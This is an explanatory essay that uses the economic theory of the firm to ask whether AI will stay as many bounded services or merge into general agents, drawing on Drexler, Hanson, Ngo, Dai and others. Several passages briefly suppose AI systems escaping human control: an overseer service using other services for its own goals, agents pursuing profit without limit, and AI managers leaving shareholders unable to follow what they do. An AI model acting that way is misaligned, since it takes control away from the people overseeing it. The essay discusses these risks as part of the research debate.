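# The theory of the firm as a model for whether AI consolidates into general agents

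## What decides whether a firm makes a thing or buys it?

AI could develop as many services, each built for a bounded task, or consolidate into a few general agents that plan and act across many kinds of work. Economists have asked a similar question about companies since the 1930s: why does a firm do some work itself and buy the rest from others? Their answers make up the theory of the firm. In 2019, the economist Robin Hanson applied this theory to a report on AI services by the researcher Eric Drexler.

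AI can consolidate at three boundaries. At the model boundary, one set of trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) does all the tasks instead of several sets dividing them. At the control boundary, one process plans and directs a whole task instead of separate processes each doing a part. At the ownership boundary, one company owns all the systems instead of several. A company can own a hundred narrow models, and one general model can serve thousands of companies, so a change at one boundary does not determine what happens at the others. Economists built the theory of the firm to explain ownership and managerial direction, so any conclusion about model weights needs a further argument.

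### Coase on the cost of prices and the cost of managers

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why anyone pays managers to coordinate production if prices do it so well. Economists of the time held that prices direct resources to where they earn most, but inside a company, a workman moves from one department to another because a manager orders him to.

Coase answered that using prices is costly. A buyer has to find out what the relevant prices are, and the parties have to negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract would avoid some of that repetition, but the further ahead it reaches, the less the buyer knows about what to ask for. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing the deal. Employment reduces these costs because the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits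 for a wage, and the employer fills in the details later. This one agreement replaces the many that the worker would otherwise need with everyone else involved in the job. Coase thought that being able to leave the details until later mattered more for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

Taken alone, the argument implies that one enormous firm should produce everything, so Coase added a second cost. As a firm takes on more transactions, each further one may cost more to organise, and the people in charge make more mistakes about where to put labour and equipment. Some inputs may also cost a large firm more, for instance because people prefer to run a small business of their own. Coase expected organising costs and mistakes to grow faster when the work is spread over long distances, when the tasks differ from one another, and when prices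 are likely to change.

A firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend to organise it. Because of the second limit, a firm can keep buying even when contracting is expensive. Suppose firm A buys parts from firm B. A could avoid the contract by taking over B's work, but A's managers may run that work worse than B's do. If the resulting loss exceeds the cost of the contract, A keeps buying.

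New technology can lead firms to make more themselves or to buy more. Coase wrote that the telephone would tend to enlarge firms by making it cheaper to organise work at a distance. He added in a footnote that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work. AI could also have either effect, because it can make both suppliers easier to find and work easier to supervise.

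### Asset specificity and hold-up

For decades economists found Coase's argument hard to test, because someone could explain any arrangement afterwards by asserting that it must have had the lower transaction costs. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, accepted this criticism and tried to answer it by identifying which features of a transaction make contracting costly.

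He began by assuming that people cannot foresee and write down everything that may happen, so their contracts are incomplete. He also assumed that some people are opportunistic and will exploit a gap in a contract when they can gain from it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out a close parallel in AI, where a designer cannot fully specify in advance what a system should be rewarded for.

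Incomplete contracts do little harm when either side can easily switch partners. Williamson's example is a supplier whose general-purpose equipment is "on wheels". If the buyer becomes unreasonable, the supplier can move the equipment to another customer at negligible cost, and the buyer can replace the supplier just as easily. The risk grows with asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner moves it to another trading partner or use. Many suppliers may compete for a contract at the start, but once the winner has built something that only this buyer needs, the two depend on each other and competition no longer protects them.

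Williamson distinguished four forms of specificity, and they call for different remedies:

- Site specificity arises when successive stages of production stand side by side and would be expensive to move. Common ownership is the usual response.
- Physical specificity arises with equipment such as the dies that shape one particular component. Here a merger may be unnecessary, because the buyer can own the dies, take them back if the supplier misbehaves, and invite new bids.
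- Human specificity arises when people learn skills on the job that are worth most in that job. It favours employing them over contracting with them.
- Dedicated assets are ordinary capacity that a supplier adds only because one customer has promised large orders. The parties seldom merge over these, and often protect themselves by each taking on some exposure to the other.

Hold-up means using a partner's dependence to demand better terms. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, illustrates it with General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. General Motors could in principle bargain for part of the value of Fisher's specialised assets, and theorists often assume it would get half. This risk can deter investment before any dispute begins. In an invented example, a press costs $8 million and is worth $10 million for making General Motors bodies but $4 million in any other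 use. General Motors could bargain over the $6 million difference. If Fisher expects to lose half of that, it expects to keep only $7 million, which is less than the press costs. It will not buy the press, although the two firms together would gain $2 million from it. Klein adds that firms know the danger and write contracts to reduce it, so actual losses are smaller than this arithmetic implies.

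According to Williamson, the two companies first tried a contract, agreeing in 1919 that General Motors would buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at a price based on cost, with compulsory arbitration of price disputes. Demand then rose far beyond the forecast. General Motors grew unhappy with the pricing terms and urged Fisher to put its plants next to the car assembly plants, but Fisher resisted. General Motors began buying Fisher stock in 1924 and completed a merger agreement in 1926. Williamson conceded that his theory does not predict this sequence in detail, and later historians of the case have disputed how far either side exploited the other.

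Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, explained the choice by who owns the assets. When contracts are incomplete, residual control over assets shapes the incentive to invest beforehand, as *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) summarises the idea. Residual control is the owner's right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If General Motors owns Fisher's plant, Fisher's managers can no longer threaten to withhold it, so General Motors can invest in the relationship with less fear. But those managers then have less reason to invest effort and ideas of their own. Integration therefore has a drawback even if the merged firm has no bureaucracy. This account also defines the firm by who owns the assets, whereas Coase defined it by who directs the work. With AI, the owner and the director may be different companies, since the company that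 directs an agent need not own the model inside it.

### The make-or-buy rule

Williamson's book gives a simple model of the make-or-buy decision, a firm's choice between producing something itself and buying it from another firm. Michael Riordan and Williamson developed the model more fully in a 1985 paper. In the simple version, the quantity the firm needs is fixed, and two cost differences depend on asset specificity, k.

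C(k) is the extra production cost of making the item in-house. It is high when many buyers want the same item, because an outside supplier can pool their orders and gain economies of scale. The supplier may also gain economies of scope, which are savings from producing several things that share inputs. As the item becomes more specific to one buyer, the supplier has less to pool, and C(k) falls towards zero.

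G(k) is the cost of managing the work in-house minus the cost of contracting for it in the market. For a standard item it is positive, because an independent supplier keeps whatever it saves and so watches its costs, while a department inside a large firm has weaker incentives and more bureaucracy. As k rises, the parties become dependent on each other and have to renegotiate after every unforeseen change. Contracting costs then rise faster than management costs, and G(k) eventually turns negative.

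The firm makes the item when C(k) + G(k) is below zero and buys it when the sum is above zero. In an invented example, C = 8 - k and G = 4 - 2k, for k from 0 to 8. The sum is 12 - 3k, so the firm buys the item when k is below 4 and makes it when k is above 4.

| k | C: extra production cost in-house | G: managing minus contracting | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 | Buy |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Buy |
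| 3 | 5 | -2 | 3 | Buy |
| 4 | 4 | -4 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 5 | 3 | -6 | -3 | Make |
| 8 | 0 | -12 | -12 | Make |

At k = 3, managing the work already costs 2 less than contracting for it, but the firm still buys because the supplier can produce the item for 5 less. At k = 5, the firm makes the item even though its production costs are 3 higher than the supplier's. A firm that compared only production costs would wrongly buy at every value of k above 4 and below 8.

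In this model a firm never integrates for production reasons alone, because the production penalty, C, never falls below zero. A larger firm can use more of its own output, which reduces its penalty and moves the switching point down from 4 towards 2, where G crosses zero. Williamson therefore expected larger firms to make more of their own components.

Much of the production penalty depends on the assumption that the firm produces only for itself. If it could build a plant of efficient size and sell the surplus to its rivals, most of the penalty would vanish. Williamson argues that firms seldom do this because rivals hesitate to depend on a competitor for an important input. On this view, C partly reflects the hazards of contracting, even though it looks like a fact about technology.

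### Evidence from car parts and from factories

The best-known early test of the theory is Monteverde and Teece's *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982). They studied 133 groups of components at General Motors and Ford, using a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate in-house production to eight variables. One variable was the engineering effort in designing the component, which was a proxy for specialised know-how, and another was whether the part was specific to one manufacturer. According to Williamson, engineering effort was highly significant, parts specific to a single supplier were candidates for in-house production, and General Motors made more of its own components than Ford did.

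The test rests on the argument that a supplier that helps develop a new part acquires know-how at the carmaker's expense, which gives it an advantage over anyone who might replace it. Monteverde and Teece write in their conclusion, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), that know-how does not pass between suppliers "like a book of blueprints". The evidence fits, but engineering effort is an indirect measure of that know-how. Heavily engineered parts may also need close coordination with the rest of the car, which Monteverde and Teece gave as a second reason to keep work in-house.

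A study of sixty make-or-buy decisions by Gordon Walker and David Weber, published two years later, gave the theory less support. Comparative production costs explained most of the choices in their sample of relatively simple parts. Williamson suggested that closer study of those cost differences would uncover more transaction costs. He may be right, but his reply brings back the old difficulty. If every production cost can turn out to be a transaction cost, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

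High specificity does not always lead to common ownership, either. Many of Toyota's subcontractors built plants beside its assembly works, far from other carmakers, and sold Toyota almost everything they made, yet they stayed separate companies. Williamson pointed to safeguards such as long relationships and supplier associations through which word of bad treatment would spread. Klier (1993), in *Transaction cost theory and Just-in-time manufacturing*, found a similar effect in questionnaire data from the three big US carmakers, which had begun to adopt Japanese production methods. The degree of mutual commitment between carmaker and supplier consistently helped to explain whether the carmaker made or bought a part. Klier's explanation is that commitment makes threats of hold-up less credible, so firms can rely on contracts where they would otherwise have to merge.

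Theorists have since built such cases into their models. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* argues that high specificity can even favour keeping the firms separate when investments take several forms and each side's alternatives affect the bargain. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's (2025) model, a long-term supply agreement is a middle case between spot markets and ownership. Buyers use spot markets when sunk costs are low. When sunk costs are large, the buyer signs a long-term agreement with an independent supplier if specificity is low, and owns the asset and employs the supplier if specificity is high.

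A larger challenge comes from data on shipments within integrated firms. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) used plant-level data from across the US goods-producing sectors to study firms that own both an upstream plant and a downstream plant that could use its output. If firms integrate to secure supplies, goods should flow from one to the other. Roughly half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to downstream plants in the same firm.

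Those plants involve no internal supply of parts for the make-or-buy rule to explain. Atalay and his co-authors propose that common ownership helps firms move intangible inputs, such as managerial know-how, between plants. Consistent with this, they found that an acquired plant comes to resemble the acquiring firm in several respects. The finding does not prove that firms buy plants to share know-how, but it weakens the assumption that firms own production chains mainly to move goods along them.

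In Williamson's model, economies of scope favour buying, because an outside supplier can spread shared inputs over many orders. Know-how complicates this, because it is a shared input that a firm can spread over its own plants. Williamson disagreed with Coase's assumption that businesses could simply buy whatever knowledge they needed, as they buy advice. He thought the sale of information was unusually open to opportunism, because a buyer cannot easily judge what information is worth before seeing it and has little reason to pay afterwards. Where that problem is severe, a firm may do better to own the plants that can use its knowledge than to sell the knowledge to them.

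## How did Drexler's AI services become a make-or-buy question?

Many researchers who worried about advanced AI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a single agent that improves itself until it surpasses people at almost everything. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, many AI services together can do whatever a general agent could do, and some of them develop new services as needed.

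### Services that build other services

An AI service delivers a bounded result with bounded time and resources. One of Drexler's examples is translation, in which the system turns one text into another and then stops. It may need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology to do this well, but its task is still bounded.

Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. A translation program does not need the ability to design new AI systems, and its developers can use far more computing power on training than any single translation would justify. They can pool data from every copy in use, as makers of self-driving cars do, and test a fixed version thoroughly before releasing it.

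AI development consists of tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting designs, testing a system and upgrading it. As AI takes over more of these tasks, it speeds up AI research, including work on the tools that perform them. Each advance can then speed up the next without any single system improving itself. Drexler points out that AI research already advances through the loosely connected work of many groups.

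If he is right, rapid self-reinforcing progress does not require general agents, which removes one common reason for expecting them. Another common reason is that they would be too useful not to build. Drexler answers that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no one service needs every ability. Customers who want something new need a way to develop a new service, so he concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value". Combining every function in one agent would also give up useful safeguards, such as testing components separately and having rival systems criticise each other's proposals.

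Drexler thinks the development of general agents is likely "unless actively prevented", because many people want them built and services that can build almost any AI system could build them too. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he worries in particular about agents that people set to make money without limit. His economic claim is only that ordinary customers would have little reason to pay for a general agent if services could do the same work. He hopes that powerful services will come first and help people control any agents that follow.

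### Specialists and tiles

Drexler's case for many services draws on how organisations divide work. A chemical company needs organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can learn their trades in parallel because each trade depends little on the others, and whoever coordinates them needs only a small part of what each knows. Drexler thinks this division would make sense even for workers without human limits on memory and communication, because knowledge falls into clusters.

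His best example from AI is a 2017 translation system built as a mixture of experts. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, these networks specialised in different aspects of the text, although nobody had assigned them specialities. This is good evidence that specialisation helps machines as well as people, but weaker evidence for separate services, since the experts were all parts of one model. A critic could cite the same system to show that a large model can contain its own division of labour.

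To explain how specialized services could add up to general ability, Drexler pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space like a tile, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service yet performs. He thinks developers could build something like this, because machine-learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as lists of numbers, with similar things given similar numbers. Software could represent tasks and services the same way and send each task to the nearest service. The Chinese retailer Alibaba was already using a similar method to recommend products from billions of items.

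When no existing service can do a task, a development service builds one that can. The development service can therefore handle a very wide range of tasks, though it is slow the first time it meets a new one because it has to obtain data and train a new system. Drexler sees less need to make each system as general as possible if the collection of services can keep growing.

Drexler's account doesn't specify how broad each AI service will be. Ten broad services or a thousand narrow ones can cover the same tasks, and which is cheaper depends on the cost of dividing the work.

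### Why the critics expected larger systems

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed to the record of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system to go from raw input to final result instead of assembling it from separately designed parts. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) quotes Shah as saying that this approach had already won in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be winning in robotics. Shah expected services to arrive first because structured systems need less computing power, but expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

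Drexler replies in his report that it is hard to say what end-to-end training would mean for a system that has to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research, since these tasks have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. He adds that skills learned elsewhere can make a system more reliable. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a system that learns only from driving may be unprepared for them. The example is a good argument for varied training, but it does not show that the training should produce separate models, because one model could learn from both roads and playgrounds. Drexler returned to the role of such broad models in 2023, after large language models came into wide use.

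Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he accepted that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

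Ngo used his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote, and the writing kept changing that impression. He could not see how one service would keep the understanding while another wrote the text. He thought that requiring people to specify a system's internal modules, or even understand them, would make the system uncompetitive, though he did not deny that a general system might have such modules.

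He also argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If AI services need common faculties too, it may be cheaper to build those once and put them in a single system. Economists call such savings economies of scope.

Even if each service stays bounded, something has to combine them for new tasks. Ngo thought an overseer service would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether a divided system can compete.

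Ngo expected pressure in the same direction from inside companies. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive. Its narrow systems may then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

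The AI blogger Peter McCluskey was less sure who was right. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey (2019) observed that building software from separate modules normally makes development easier, but that this seems to matter less in machine learning, where systems often relearn abilities they could have obtained from another component. As a test, he proposed counting the independently trained modules in a self-driving car. There should be more than ten if Drexler was broadly right, and fewer if he was wrong about modularity. McCluskey did a quick search but found no clear answer.

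McCluskey also considered how much keeping work divided would slow it down. Under Drexler's approach, people would break the search for a cancer cure into narrower goals, with AI help, and check that each was acceptable. McCluskey thought this might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with a general agent working alone. The delay resembles a transaction cost. He expected most people to accept it for the sake of safety, but he found the example "close enough to be unsettling".

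### Hanson's review

Robin Hanson published his review of Drexler's report on 14 February 2019. He had argued for years that one AI system was unlikely to leap ahead of the rest of the world, because innovations seldom come in large pieces that are hard to divide. He calls the degree to which they do "lumpiness", and he found a similar argument about the lumpiness of tasks in Drexler's report. He traced the report's vision to 1988 work by Drexler and Mark Miller on "agoric computing", in which small software modules with their own resources and property rights provide services to one another.

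Hanson then turned the dispute into a question about firms:

1. The critics agree with Drexler that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than their insides. They part from him in thinking that efficient production may create large lumps, each covering a wide range of tasks.
2. Marx and Engels expected something similar of capitalism. One monopolist would come to dominate each industry, and the monopolists would merge into a few enormous firms. People who share this fear also point to collusion and political corruption, but efficient large-scale production is one of their standard reasons.
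3. Economists and business scholars have since studied what makes firms large. A firm tends to do better by making something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its core decisions, or when a contract with an outsider is hard to write.
4. Where neither condition holds, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Most scholars therefore do not expect unregulated firms to become huge.
5. By implication, small should also be the default for AI services, and anyone who predicts a huge lump needs to explain why its tasks are so costly to separate.

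Hanson calls the subject "make versus buy" and names neither Coase nor Williamson. The third step is nevertheless close to Williamson's make-or-buy rule.

Drexler also responded to people who were impressed by how little visible structure machine-learning systems have. He wrote that even the best systems of the time had a lot of structure, and that much larger ones would need much more. He compared believing otherwise to the beginner's mistake of thinking that a large program can do without structure. This is a fair point against anyone who imagines a general mind with no internal structure, but Ngo had already allowed for internal modules. A company with departments can still pursue a single strategy, so internal structure serves Drexler's purpose only if people can inspect the connections between the parts and prevent one part from directing all the others.

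Hanson thought that firms also grow large for reasons unrelated to productive efficiency, so he argued that if large AI firms are dangerous, governments should give priority to removing those reasons. He listed incentives to create patent pools, in which companies share their patents, and the fixed costs of complying with regulation, which are a smaller burden for a large firm. He also included taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not to transfers within them. Such a tax can lead a company to do work in-house that a supplier would do better. Finally, he cited the lack of common-carrier rules in new network industries. A common carrier must serve all customers on similar terms, so they have less reason to build or buy their own network.

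### Three boundaries in one argument

The review treats large firms and large AI systems as the same kind of thing, but the critics were mostly discussing the systems. Neither Shah nor Ngo argued that one company would own everything. Shah's case for end-to-end training and Ngo's point about shared faculties concern the model boundary, because both are reasons to use one set of trained weights for many tasks. The overseer service and the redundant chief executive concern the control boundary.

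Some invented arrangements illustrate how far the boundaries can come apart:

| Arrangement | Trained models | Direction of the work | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs a hundred bounded services | Many | Divided | One |
| Many companies build bounded services on one general model | One | Divided | Many |
| Ten rival companies each sell a general agent | Ten | Unified within each agent | Ten |
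| An agent hires specialist services from many companies | Many | Unified | Many |

Drexler's model allows for the company with a hundred services, even if it has no competitors. The ten rival companies would be selling what he hoped to make unnecessary. Drexler wrote that automated AI research could remain spread across many groups, or that one group with fast-improving private tools could pull far ahead. Neither outcome would require changing how the research tasks fit together. He described the centralisation of organisations, the integration of tools and the structure of tasks as "only loosely coupled".

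Drexler's account of training costs gives a reason for owners to grow while their services stay small. When many copies of a system share what they learn, the cost of training is spread across all of them. If training costs $100 million, for example, that comes to $100,000 per copy for a thousand copies, but only $100 per copy for a million. The developer with the most customers therefore has a large advantage, even if each copy only translates.

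Hanson's policies target ownership, so they could succeed without removing the original danger. Breaking up the company with a hundred services would not make any service more bounded, and helping ten agent companies compete would still leave ten general agents. Ownership still matters because independent suppliers have more reason to expose one another's faults, and a single owner can more easily put all its services under one directing process.

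The make-or-buy rule helps explain when a firm takes over its supplier's work, but not how broad the supplier should be. If Ngo is right about shared faculties, they would add to what a supplier already saves by pooling orders. Thousands of companies might then each follow the rule and decide to buy, and together concentrate a very large amount of work in the same general model.

Hanson's test of tight coordination is more useful at the control boundary. A translator can work alone because they receive a complete text and return a finished one. Writing an essay, Ngo's example, is different because every paragraph could change the plan for the rest, which favours one process that keeps track of the whole essay. Even at the control boundary, the default towards small systems depends on AI systems having something like the management costs that burden large firms. Wei Dai questioned that assumption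 in an argument about economies of scale.

### A century of company data

Hanson's analogy also rests on a historical claim, that people have vastly overestimated how easy it is to make huge firms under capitalism. Evidence from Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024) makes this claim harder to accept as it stands. They digitised US tax statistics from 1918 to 2018, which group corporations by size, and estimated the largest corporations' share of the total.

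Between the early 1930s and 2018, the top 1 percent of corporations increased their share of corporate assets from 70 to 97 percent. The share of the top 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. Sales were less concentrated but moved the same way, with the top 1 percent going from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018. Most major sectors followed the general trend, at different times:

| Average asset share of the top 1 percent | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
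|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Marx was more accurate about the direction of change than Hanson's summary suggests. The largest firms' share of production grew for most of a century, so recent events such as the spread of the internet cannot fully explain the growth. If there is a default towards small firms, it did not prevent this.

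The figures do not support the prediction that a few firms would run everything. The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 percent grew from roughly 4,600 companies to 58,000. Kwon and colleagues found similar increases in concentration when they followed a fixed number of businesses, such as the largest 500 in manufacturing, so the growth in the number of corporations does not explain the trend. But they note that studies of only the very largest companies, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends.

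The figures do not measure market power either. A national company that opens in a new town can increase competition there while its share of the whole economy rises. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but less so as an analogy for AI, where the critics expected single systems to spread across more and more kinds of work.

Hanson could fairly reply that his claim was about unregulated firms. American companies operated under antitrust law, which may have kept some smaller, and under taxes and compliance costs, which he blamed for making others larger. We can't separate these effects from productive efficiency by looking at the trend alone. Economists have proposed many causes for the rise since the 1980s, including economies of scale, weaker antitrust enforcement, an ageing population and low interest rates. Kwon and colleagues argue that a full explanation must also fit the earlier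 decades and the different timing across industries.

In a shorter account of the research, Kwon and colleagues suggest that technology may have made large organisations easier to run by easing the knowledge problem, the difficulty of gathering centrally what many scattered people know. They report that some people expect generative AI to continue this trend, but add that future technology might instead make decentralised coordination more efficient. Coase noted the same uncertainty about the telephone.

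## Do the costs that limit firms also limit AI systems?

The management costs that limit firms arise in organisations of people. If AI workers can share goals and knowledge more fully than people can, these costs may shrink, which would remove a large part of Hanson's case for small AI services.

### Copies that share one goal

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) considered a company whose workers are all AIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. Companies benefit from growing, for example by spreading fixed costs over more output. In Dai's account, they stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. Much of this cost arises because people want different things. Employees pursue their own interests, managers have to monitor them, and each side withholds information the other could use. Dai expected AI workers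 with a shared goal to eliminate almost all of these costs.

Dai also saw gains from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose a component costs $10 to make and an extra one is worth $20 to a manufacturer, but the only supplier charges $25. The manufacturer doesn't buy it, although the sale would create $10 of value. If the companies merged, one division could supply the other at cost. On efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not control the whole economy, and thought some countries might nationalise their industries to achieve this.

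Rohin Shah replied in the comments that shared goals would not remove every cost. In Shah's experience, the main difficulty at large companies was that the plan was too large and complex to understand easily, even for an employee who wanted it to succeed. AI workers that shared the company's goals would still need to learn their part of the plan, and explaining it to them could take a lot of work.

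Dai answered that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who intervenes only when coordination would help. Shah objected that such divisions would no longer have to survive on their own, but Dai thought separate profit-and-loss accounts could expose the bad ones. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai's answer gives good reason to expect one owner but less reason to expect one directing process, because nearly independent divisions could look a lot like Drexler's services.

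Shah noted that AI services built for separate tasks would probably still have conflicts of interest. Dai concluded that competition would push the economy from services towards general agents. Unlike Ngo's point about shared faculties, Dai's conclusion would hold even if a general agent were no better than a specialist at any single task.

The economists Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that the obstacles that stop firms from growing without limit seem intrinsic to humans. People can put only part of what they know into words, and most dislike work, so employers have to monitor them. AI agents, by contrast, can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design the agents' rewards to prevent shirking.

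Such firms could grow in scale because agents produce training data as they work, and the firm can copy any improvement to all of them. They could also grow in scope if skills learned in one industry transfer to others. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. As AI makes it cheaper to keep dissimilar capabilities in one firm, and as different markets come to value similar capabilities, the economy changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If real economies behave like this, years of stable specialisation would be poor evidence that it will last.

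In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all of Google's middle managers. The copies review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, while a central version learns from what they have seen. Patel is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right. A company that can copy any expert has less reason to pay another firm's markup. Patel cites Coase to argue that cheaper internal coordination will make firms much larger.

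Patel does not think one firm will inevitably absorb the economy, because a company's internal plans can drift away from reality unless profits and losses correct them. He also expects the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, since AI managers would know everything about the company and shareholders would know almost nothing. He expects the company to run on more than one set of weights, with many copies being specialised versions of the central AI, because complex skills seem to take up a lot of a model's capacity. The copies could still share most factual knowledge, which takes up little.

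Copies of an AI model may have trouble sharing what they learn on the job. Copying the model's weights is easy, but text summaries of what each copy later learns use up the limited amount a model can read at once, and further training may overwrite older skills. Some people doubt that economics will apply to advanced AI at all. They argue that people need prices and contracts because they cannot read one another's minds or copy one another's skills, while AI systems might do both and merge into one mind whose parts have no need to trade. This argument assumes that sharing knowledge stays easy once the copies start working.

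### When local knowledge can travel

The knowledge problem, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described in 1945, is a separate reason to leave decisions to the people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to work out what happens if AI can record and transfer what those people know.

Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might run cafes. Everyone decides how much to invest in the business before they bargain over the proceeds. Two numbers describe the return on a manager's extra effort:

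- λ is how many times more that effort yields when head office directs both cafes together.
- α is the fraction of its value that the manager could still obtain alone, without head office.

If λ is greater than 1 + 3α, the business creates more value when head office owns both cafes. If α is 0.2, for example, any λ above 1.6 is enough. Central ownership can also be better when λ is lower, if head office's own investment matters enough.

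The result reverses if only the managers can hold the local knowledge. Head office can do nothing useful with a cafe without its manager's knowledge, and owning the cafe weakens the manager's incentive to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can extract the same knowledge from sales records, head office can own both the cafe and the knowledge, and the first result applies again.

Head office also has to process what it receives. If there are N similar managers and head office can handle K of their cafes, central ownership is better when λ exceeds (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For ten cafes and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.5 if head office can handle five cafes and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Mrs. Fields Cookies tried this kind of control in the 1980s, using a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

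Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local ownership may become more practical if AI gives local managers knowledge that only head office used to have. A cafe owner, for example, might then have less need of a franchise. They also expect local control to survive where a decision cannot wait for a distant computer or where the law requires a person to make it. Even AI systems will need some discretion, because no contract between them can cover everything that might happen. On balance, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still predict larger firms and less independence for local managers.

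### Cheaper markets

AI also makes it cheaper to do without a large organisation. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. Agents could learn prices, negotiate terms and monitor compliance very cheaply, so Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and keep negotiating for months. The savings may be smaller than they first appear, because everyone else can use agents too. For example, if AI makes it almost free to write a customised job application, employers receive more of them and have to spend more on screening.

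In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect large companies in fast-changing fields to break up as markets become cheaper to use. They argue that a shared protocol, a common standard for exchanging requests and results, reduces the number of connections that have to be maintained. Twenty software services need 190 links to connect directly to one another, but only 20 if each connects to the protocol. A customer's agent can then use many specialist suppliers for one job. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for business agents, and they have not yet tested their model on company data.

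Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly the same count to argue for centralisation, since a head office also replaces a web of links between managers with one link to each manager. The count supports having a hub but doesn't settle who should own it, since the hub can be a company or a public standard.

Someone also has to check the suppliers' combined work. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, checking a task that involves m suppliers costs b·m^γ + d·q·m². The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's part, which grows slowly, with γ below 1, if the same tests can serve many tasks. The second is the cost of making sure that the parts agree, where q is the share of suppliers whose work has to be consistent. With illustrative values of b = d = 1 and γ = 0.5, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the total cost from 2 to 4 if no parts have to agree, and from 10 to 132 if half of them do.

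They therefore expect more separation in research and content work, where people can review the results and easily replace a supplier, than in financial ledgers or safety-critical control. How fast a field changes matters too. A legal AI specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules over hundreds of clients. In logistics or manufacturing, where knowledge is more stable, they expect AI to help large firms grow.

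Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, ask which parts of a specialised AI product will separate from the rest. Companies that sell such products to lawyers or accountants can "go headless" by giving up their own user interface and letting a general-purpose agent call their functions. The authors, one of whom works at an AI company, think this suits tasks that are easy to check, such as extracting data from documents. An audit conclusion needs evidence, review and a professional's sign-off, so they advise its provider to keep control of these. A legal AI company might do both, offering citation checks to any agent while keeping control of the process that produces court briefs.

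In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar base the choice on what it costs to verify a result and whether responsibility for it can be transferred. If verification is expensive or responsibility cannot be transferred, whoever is responsible for the result needs to control the evidence and sign-off. An agent can take different steps each time it runs the same request, so the evidence has to include those steps as well as the answer.

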